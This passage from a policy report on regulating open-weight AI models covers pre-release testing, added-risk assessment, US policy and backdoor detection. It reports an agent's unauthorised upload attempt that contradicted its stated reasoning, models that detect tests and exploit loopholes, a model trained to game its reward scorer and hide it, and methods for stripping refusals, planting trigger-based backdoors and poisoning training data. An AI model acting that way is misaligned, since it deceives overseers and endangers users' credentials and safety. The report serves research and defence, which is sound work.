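Restricted downloads are less reliable than access through a service, because a single approved user can leak the file. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later. A developer that would regard a full release as a disaster should not depend on restricted downloads.

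### Which small models would be exempt

A single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. Tse and colleagues suggest only simplified tests and self-governance for models well below the most advanced ones, a group that would almost certainly include Apertus 8B.

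But small size should not guarantee an exemption. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that are both small in terms of the hardware they need. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion parameters but takes up only about 65 GB, because OpenAI stored most of the weights at just over 4 bits each. It runs on a single 80 GB processor, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB of memory.

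Training time is also an unreliable guide. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train the 120b model, about a third as many as the first Apertus 70B took, though on slightly different processors. Yet OpenAI considered gpt-oss capable enough to need one of the most thorough tests any developer has published for an open-weight model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Most developers of open-weight models had tested whether the version they were about to publish refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

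They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They asked whether such a person could bring gpt-oss to the capability level that OpenAI calls "High" in its internal rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

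Wallace and colleagues compared their versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High. They also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with human experts' scores where they had them.

| Test | Human score | Result for gpt-oss after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
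| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below |
| Complete attacks on simulated computer networks | No human score | 0% without hints |

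A "strong individual expert" here means one who scored better than 80% of the experts tested. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored about zero on the first test because it refused to answer, which shows that refusal tests reveal little about what an attacker could do with the weights. The model did much better on written knowledge than on working out why an experiment had failed, and a novice in a laboratory would need help with both.

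In biology, the specially trained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. That lead disappeared when OpenAI tested the final version for its model card. On a separate set of biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the specially trained version scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The cybersecurity version gained little from its extra training and still scored below o3.

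OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close, so it expected the release to add little risk. It published the weights on 5 August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Their training material was fairly small and most tests were harmless stand-ins for real attacks, so a determined group might get more out of the model than they did. They also did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overstated the risk gpt-oss added.

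Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only against the last. Suppose every new open-weight model scored 4 points more than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each step would look small, but ten releases would raise the score by 40 points. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison. Wallace and colleagues add that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, so an exemption that is reasonable today would need regular review.

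### Developers judge their own models

OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, set the limit and made the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise this process in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, saying the company relied on internal rules that can change and had no external oversight.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. But it considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

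METR made 17 of the recommendations. One of the most urgent was that OpenAI state clearly what results would put a model at High. The company answered that it had set thresholds internally before the tests, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not what score would have stopped the release.

Supporters of mandatory testing can reply that this supports their proposal. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the limits and publish the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers could then submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their model meets the standard. The institutes would still depend on developers for access and technical help, but developers would no longer decide alone what counts as a pass.

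Governments have not gone that far. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most such measures remain voluntary. The US government has since set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it leaves out open-weight models from US companies. According to the irreversibility argument, those models most need testing before release.

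### Foreign laboratories may not take part

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American companies had to test their models and Chinese companies did not, an attacker could download a Chinese model. A similar gap in testing appeared after OpenAI's study, when DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks and, according to Özcan and colleagues, published no comparable tests.

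Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because it is also in China's interest. Some evidence supports this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international exchange among AI safety researchers, describes managing the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest and recommends testing what happens after malicious fine-tuning. Z.AI helped write the framework and released GLM-5.3 in stages, which also suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer takes the problem seriously.

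None of this obliges any company to withhold a model, and a company that refuses to cooperate could undo much of the benefit. Testing in only some countries would still provide useful warning. The best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by months, so finding a dangerous ability in a closed model gives governments and companies some time to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it.

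### Tests can miss later improvements

A model can become more dangerous after it passes pre-release tests. People may find better ways to train it, connect it to more powerful tools or combine it with other models. OpenAI's study examined only part of this. METR points out that the study did not cover, for example, what would happen if a biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then published the new weights for others to build on.

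Tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes an important change to a model's training, design or tools. They also want developers to check periodically whether many small advances have added up to a serious one. But a developer can't retest every version that other people make, and it can't withdraw the original if a later test goes badly. The only real protection is to set the limit for release well below the point of serious danger, which means holding back some models that would have been harmless.

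### Closed companies may gain from strict rules

Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if its open-weight competitors faced delays. Amodei answers that a ban would protect American AI companies but has never been his goal, and that he wants closed models, including Anthropic's, to face the same tests.

The same tests would still affect developers differently. A closed company whose model did badly could add filters and sell it anyway, while an open-weight developer might have to withhold its model. Large companies can also afford testing more easily. Few universities could pay to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget, so without the exemption for less capable models, the rules would hurt projects like Apertus.

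The leading US AI companies want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that lawmakers grant it on the condition that the companies release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then no longer use safety tests as an excuse to release nothing, although it would matter a great deal who ran the evaluations.

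## The case for regulating use instead of release

Tests before release measure what a model can do. Some researchers and officials prefer to judge a release by its added risk, meaning the harm people could do with the model that they couldn't already do with other tools. When the added risk is small, they see little reason to withhold the weights. They would aim most rules at people who misuse models and at companies that host models or build products on them.

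This view overlaps with Amodei's, since he also opposes a ban and would exempt weaker models. The main disagreement is that Amodei wants developers of capable models to show that a release is acceptable, while supporters of use-based rules want governments to show that a restriction is necessary. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's response to his post, recommends rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

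### Six steps for assessing added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method. The paper adapts it from computer security, where specialists work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Many of the 25 authors worked at universities, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models.

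They applied the method to a 2023 study by Julian Hazell on spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient.

| Step | What an assessor needs to find out | What Hazell's study covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would send the emails, and how a model would help | Covered: low-skilled criminals plan the scam and leave the writing to a model |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm phishing does without open models | Partly: examples of successful scams, but no overall estimate |
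| 3. Existing defences | How well email filters and other protections already work | Not adequately: little analysis of their effectiveness |
| 4. Added risk | Whether open models get more emails past those defences | No evidence |
| 5. New defences | Whether people could adapt cheaply to any increase | Partly: some AI-based defences, but not whether anyone needs them |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Not examined |

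As an example with invented figures, suppose criminals send 100,000 phishing emails a month and filters stop 98% of them. Of the 2,000 people who receive one, 1% hand over a password, making 20 victims. A new open model then makes the emails more convincing, so 1.5% of recipients fall for them and the number of victims rises to 30, an added risk of 10 victims a month. If email companies respond with filters that stop 99%, the number falls to 15, which is lower than before the model came out.

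How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. If criminals could already get equally convincing emails from an older open model, the new release adds none. An assessor could also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model through a company's service, but would have to check how well that service blocks phishing. This is hard to block because a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks harmless even when a criminal sends it.

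Researchers rarely have good evidence of how much open models add to the danger of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven misuse studies and found gaps in all but one, which covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They stress that the gaps don't make the other six studies wrong, but that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the danger.

They also made two preliminary assessments of their own in early 2024. They found little added risk from open models that search for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Once someone had fine-tuned an image model for this purpose and shared it, people with no technical skill could use it. Many of these models were small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook,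 so small size did not protect against this misuse.

The software assessment is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and its example of an open model was Llama 2, which is far weaker than current models. The method can still produce a new answer, but someone has to repeat the assessment as models improve.

It also can't settle a release decision by itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

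### The NTIA's advice in 2024

The US government reached a similar position in July 2024. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to review powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA said in its *Recommendations* that the evidence about added risk was not enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

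The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one. Officials would keep a list of possible dangers, each with warning signs and planned responses. Closed models would give early warning of abilities that open-weight models might later gain. Restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, and the NTIA called the time before open-weight models caught up the "policymaking runway".

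The agency suggested some responses that did not involve weights. Better email filters could reduce phishing, and where a model helped people make dangerous objects, the government could restrict the physical materials. The agency also warned against relying on size to identify dangerous models. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests, although only the larger model had enough parameters to meet the official definition of a powerful model.

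NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists three drawbacks of monitoring: the cost to the government, the burden on smaller companies and the chance of spending a lot of money without reducing the risk much. But restricting the release of weights could slow safety research and push talent abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing theirs.

### What the US has done since

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new one that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House described the testing plan to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not intend to publish it. The plan asks companies to submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost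 ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models are exempt.

This departs from the NTIA's advice. The agency wanted the government to test closed models as an early warning, but it also wanted criteria for deciding which open-weight models needed tests before release. Xinhua reported that officials might review exempt models later if their abilities increased sharply, but the weights could already be public by then.

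In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticises the exemption. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the new version less strictly just because more people will be able to copy it.

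The government has since looked for other ways to limit Chinese models. In November 2026, officials were considering making US companies disclose which Chinese models they used, but had not restricted the models themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That month, the administration also placed new limits on remote access to advanced American chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). Those limits apply to the computing power needed to train models, not to published weights. Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what any new AI policy would look like.

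### The Open-Weight Paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case against relying on release restrictions. He argues that people who can't get a model legally will look for another route, such as an unofficial copy, a foreign service or a tool their employer has banned. Restrictions may then make AI use harder for authorities to see without making it much safer.

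Gomes supports this with evidence of people evading other restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Neither example involves model weights. The employees used tools that companies had already made public, and a smuggler can't copy weights that nobody has released unless someone steals them first. The argument is more convincing when a close substitute exists, such as a Chinese model with the same abilities.

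Gomes also points out that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. Keeping weights private doesn't stop this kind of misuse on its own. But OpenAI can monitor or shut down its fine-tuning service, which no one can do with a downloaded model.

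His alternative is to spread the controls over four layers, so that one can work where another fails.

| Layer | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips keep a signed record of large training runs | Older chips would stay in use for years |
| Software | Developers test models before release and mark their output | Users can remove safeguards and sometimes the marks |
| Institutions | Countries agree on standards, audits and incident reports | Enforcement depends on governments cooperating |
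| Liability | Companies that sell harmful modified models pay damages | People with no commercial purpose are largely out of reach |

The hardware layer is the most ambitious. Gomes proposes three initial rules: chips would log every training run above a set size, the most advanced models would run only on approved installations, and chips would report regularly to an oversight body or lose some of their abilities. He accepts that governments could abuse these powers to watch legitimate research or favour certain companies, so he wants several parties to authorise any enforcement, with public logs and independent audits.

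Logging would miss much of the fine-tuning that worries him. If the threshold were a thousandth of the compute used to train the first Apertus 8B, fine-tuning an 8B model on 10 million tokens would take only about 1/1,500 of the threshold. A threshold low enough to include that fine-tuning would also include a huge amount of ordinary work.

A different problem with Gomes's rule for the most advanced models is that it amounts to another way of restricting release. A model that runs only on approved installations isn't open-weight in the usual sense, even if anyone can download the file. Supporters of testing might well welcome that restriction.

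### How release rules could hurt small projects

Supporters of use-based rules predict that restrictions meant for dangerous models would burden harmless small projects most, mainly because of fixed costs. A hypothetical $200,000 safety audit would use up 10% of the budget of a $2 million project, but 0.2% of a $100 million one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in early 2024, so the same audit would have added about 3%. If every version needed its own audit, auditing all 16 models in Apertus Mini would cost $3.2 million.

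Liability for other people's changes could be worse, because a small project can't know how much it might owe. If a university publishes a model and a stranger fine-tunes it to defraud pensioners, the university can't see the fraud or close the stranger's account. Kapoor and colleagues say such duties are difficult, if not impossible, for open developers to meet. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by holding responsible whoever made or sold the harmful version, as Gomes suggests.

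Hosting sites could become more cautious too. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, far too many for its staff to examine by hand. A site that faced heavy penalties for hosting a dangerous model might demand a test certificate for every upload or refuse whole categories of models. A large company could publish its model on its own servers, but volunteers who depend on free hosting might have nowhere to publish theirs.

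Supporters of this view prefer rules on hosting to limits on release, but hosting rules could easily cause the same trouble. A duty to remove models that a site knows people built for abuse would be much easier to meet than a duty to guarantee that every model is safe. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar distinction for fake sexual images. They think it is too late to stop general image models from spreading, but that sites can and should crack down on versions adapted for abuse.

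Some developers might not publish at all. A university earns little or nothing when a stranger downloads its model, so even a small chance of a lawsuit could outweigh what the university gains from releasing it. Other people would then lose the chance to study or improve the model. These losses are hard to measure because a cancelled release leaves little public record.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

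If small community projects stopped publishing models, their users would still need AI, and some would turn to closed services, where they would have less control over their access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that a small group increasingly decides who may use the most advanced models, on national-security grounds and on terms that outsiders can't see.

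Others would download a model from a large company. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model, according to the Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report. Ukraine can keep and adapt its copy, but it depends on Google for newer versions.

Many would choose a Chinese model. The three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese in October 2026, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted such models uncritically. Using them may also weaken security. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards, and says that several wrote less secure code for some users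 than for others.

The exemption Amodei supports would prevent most of these harms if it worked in practice, but it would hardly help if a small project needed an expensive audit to prove it was exempt.

### Small increases can add up

Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only against the last, and their warning applies to any decision based on added risk. But the method of Kapoor and colleagues also allows an assessor to compare every release with the level of risk on one fixed date. In the invented phishing example, the assessor would measure how far the number of victims had risen above the original 20, not above last month's total. The NTIA's thresholds would have a similar effect, because a gradual increase would eventually cross one.

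But a fixed threshold again raises the question of whether to restrict release. Once the total risk is too high, a government can't withdraw the earlier models. It can either strengthen defences against all of them or block the next release, which would penalise that developer for risk that others had mostly created. The NTIA accepted this possibility and kept restrictions as an option.

The government would also need to act quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which leaves little time to notice a danger, agree on a response and pass a law. Use-based rules therefore need good monitoring from the start, and a review that leaves out open-weight models provides less of it.

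### People who run models privately

Use-based rules are also hard to enforce against someone who runs a model at home, where no provider can monitor their use. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) says that most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models, but calls for the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use them.

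MacCarthy thinks the law can reach further than critics suppose. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's computers, and a government can regulate both. He compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which can improve public safety even if some criminals still get guns. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

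Guns are a poor comparison, however, because weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the US failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. Cloud companies could refuse to host a model as large as Kimi K3, but rules on use are hardest to enforce for models that run on a laptop. Those models are usually also the least dangerous.

Many crimes committed with an AI model leave traces outside it. A fraudster who uses a model on a private laptop to write emails still has to send them over a network and collect the money through an account. Police can investigate both, and banks and email companies can learn from each attempt. Victims still suffer, but one attempt usually does limited harm, and society can improve its defences afterwards.

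Punishing misuse works much less well against someone trying to start a pandemic, because punishment would not undo the damage. Physical controls, such as screening DNA orders, could still stop an attacker who had a capable model. If those controls were not good enough, keeping a new model's weights private would be the only dependable protection against their misuse.

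## Can outsiders find out what a model contains?

Testing before release and rules on use both work better when outsiders can tell what a model will do. Nobody can look through a model's weights and list everything it will do. Supporters of open models say that anyone can examine published weights, which is true in the sense that anyone can experiment on them.

### What researchers can do with the weights

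People with their own copy of a model can test it as often as they like. They can also attack it with the tools criminals would use, which Tse and colleagues consider more realistic than sending questions to a company's service. With two versions of a model, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which ones changed. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced of its time.

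An experiment at Anthropic suggests that outsiders are better able to find out what a model contains when they have its weights and training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Most open-weight developers publish only the weights, though, so outsiders usually have less to work with than the successful teams did.

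The weights are hard to interpret because a single number has no meaning of its own, and one behaviour can come from millions of numbers that also affect other behaviours. Researchers can calculate how the model responds to any particular text, but they can't use the weights to find every text that makes it misbehave.

Trying every possible text is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years.

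### The Qwen upload attempt

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can still find unexpected behavior by testing the model, as a case from October 2026 shows. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, even though its written reasoning indicated it wouldn't. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

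The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Someone who tested 10,000 actions would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it. But if a service's agents take 10 million actions a week, they could make up to 100 attempts in that time.

Cohere published its raw records, and other researchers soon questioned its interpretation. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains that Alibaba may have trained the model on practice tasks that stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, and the model may simply have learned to do the same. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere started a network command and let the model finish it, because this steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere says the model made the original attempt without this help.

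Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published its own tests in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The company replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. The model filled in 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, which is evidence against a fixed secret address. But Wes (2026) points out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that every replay began after the model had started the command. The replays therefore can't show how often the model would start one unprompted.

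Public weights let a second company check the claim within days, which would have been much harder with a closed model, but they did not reveal what caused the behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere itself says that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. If Alibaba had published its practice tasks, anyone could have searched them for the server's address.

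Two months earlier, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) had relayed the news site Rest of World's finding that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. The Qwen case doesn't clearly change that. But because backdoors are so hard to find, the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

Researchers have deliberately put backdoors into open-weight models to see whether anyone would notice. In an experiment that cost less than $50 in total, the security company ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a laptop, so that a chosen phrase would make it hand over a software project's passwords and access keys. It then ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the model handed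 over the credentials in all 50 tests with the phrase and worked normally in all 50 without it.

Fifty tests are not many, but even a backdoor that worked nine times out of ten would be a serious problem. An organisation that tried only normal requests would have had no reason to reject the model. ProjectDiscovery sells security tools, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks. Its warning still matters for community-built models, because many people download versions that strangers have edited, often to remove refusals, without checking what else has changed.

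In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Pillar Security and Fujitsu got a similar result with a much larger model, the same Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that Cohere had tested. They changed 32.8 million of its 176 billion parameters, about 0.02%, aiming to make a trigger phrase switch off the model's refusals without affecting anything else. They made a separate altered copy for each of two standard sets of harmful requests and counted how often the model gave a genuinely harmful answer.

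| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model gave a harmful answer to one HarmBench request and the original gave harmful answers to two, so the altered model would have scored as slightly safer on an ordinary safety test. A general knowledge test would hardly have helped either, since an altered copy answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

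The study also shows what researchers can learn from a model's internal activity once they know where to look. All the changes were in a part of the model that looks up stored information. In a tiny model built for the experiment, the trigger worked 96.6% of the time, but only 0.32% of the time when the researchers blocked that part's response to it. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, which an outside investigator would not.

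### What 250 documents mean for small models

A backdoor can also get into a model through its training data, without anyone altering the finished file. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on this so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

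A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make small models easier targets, because they often train on less text, so the same percentage would mean fewer documents. The new result suggests that small and large models are roughly equally vulnerable, so small size doesn't protect a model from planted text, but it doesn't seem to make the attack much easier either.

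A small dataset might offer some protection, since it gives an attacker fewer places to insert documents and leaves the developer less to check. But small models no longer always have small datasets. Apertus 1.5 8B was trained on 19 trillion tokens, more than the 70B version. In that much text, 420,000 tokens would be about one token in every 45 million.

The experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents would be enough to affect Apertus. None of the models trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Apertus 1.5 8B trained on nearly 2,400. In a separate test on a Pythia model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the original training would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and a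 more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the total. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A community project that collects fine-tuning examples from strangers therefore can't rely on its honest contributors to outweigh a dishonest one.

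### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better tests would catch more backdoors, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt they could catch all of them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a company that trains a classifier for a client. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and refusals.

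Honest training produces a model *h*. Dishonest training produces a model *h\** and a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a small change to any input and get the answer they want, such as approval for a loan the model would otherwise refuse. The backdoor is undetectable if every test *D* that a computer could run in a reasonable time satisfies

|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h\**) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*).

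Here, *D* = 1 means the test flags the model as suspicious. *n* measures the strength of the cryptography, and ε(*n*) shrinks extremely quickly as *n* grows. In other words, no practical test flags backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the theorem. One applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, as almost all cryptographers believe. In that case, a tester who can only send inputs to the model can't find any input for which the clean and backdoored models give different outputs. Someone with the weights might still see that the model contains something unusual.

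The other version is more worrying for open models, because the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the complete model and all its training data. This version applies only to certain simple models that start with a large set of random numbers and leave them fixed during training. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems are too hard for computers to solve, including one closely related to the problems that newer encryption methods rely on.

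Nobody has proved the same for language models trained in the usual way. The stronger version requires the dishonest trainer to choose the random numbers in secret. If outsiders supplied them and could check that the trainer had used them, this particular attack would fail. The theorem also leaves open whether someone could remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

### What detectors have achieved

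Backdoors that people plant in practice may be much easier to find than those in the proof. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls hidden behaviour in weights nearly impossible to spot through conventional scanning. Malware scanners look for malicious code, and the weights contain none. Newer detectors instead look for signs of a backdoor in how the model processes text.

Microsoft described one in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to Briefly's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, it uses three signs:

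- The model concentrates on the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its response becomes much more predictable than usual. A request for a poem about joy could have many different answers, but a trigger may produce the same answer every time.
- The model tends to reveal examples from its poisoned training data, including the trigger itself.

The leaked examples may be the most useful sign, because they give a scanner likely phrases to test instead of 10²⁵ random ones. Inspecting the model's internal processing requires the weights, which gives open-weight models a security advantage. Microsoft says the scanner raises few false alarms. But it can probably catch a backdoor that always produces the same response more easily than one like BadEngram, which lets the model answer many requests in different ways.

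The Hugging Face model card for *Trojaned Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Blue Pineapple Protocol)* reports a detector with an AUC of 1.0 on Qwen models, meaning it gave every backdoored model a higher suspicion score than every clean one. It also reports that the method works on Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and that attackers who train against it can weaken the signal but not remove it. These results have not been peer reviewed, and a perfect score on models the developer knew about is little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker using a new method.

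Detectors would need to be extremely accurate to screen a whole site. With two million models on Hugging Face, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Scanning the few models an organisation is considering would be far more practical.

### What published training data adds

Training data can help explain strange behaviour that the weights alone can't. Ai2 released a tool for this, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. When one of Ai2's OLMo models writes an answer, the tool looks for long passages in it that also appear word for word in the training text, then shows the documents that contain them. For the 32B version of OLMo 2, it searches about 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds, using an index that Ai2 prepared in advance.

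If an OLMo model had tried to contact an unfamiliar server, researchers could have used a tracing tool to search its training data for the address straight away. A matching document wouldn't necessarily be the cause, because the model might have learned the same thing elsewhere. The tool would also miss a document that expressed the idea in different words. And it traces only what the model has written, so it can't find the source of a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

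Pythia's saved training stages can help researchers find out when a behaviour appeared. EleutherAI published 154 stages for each model, along with the training data in the order it was used. A researcher who found a trigger in the final version could test the middle stage, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. If the behaviour didn't come and go during training, eight tests would be enough to find the two neighbouring stages between which it appeared.

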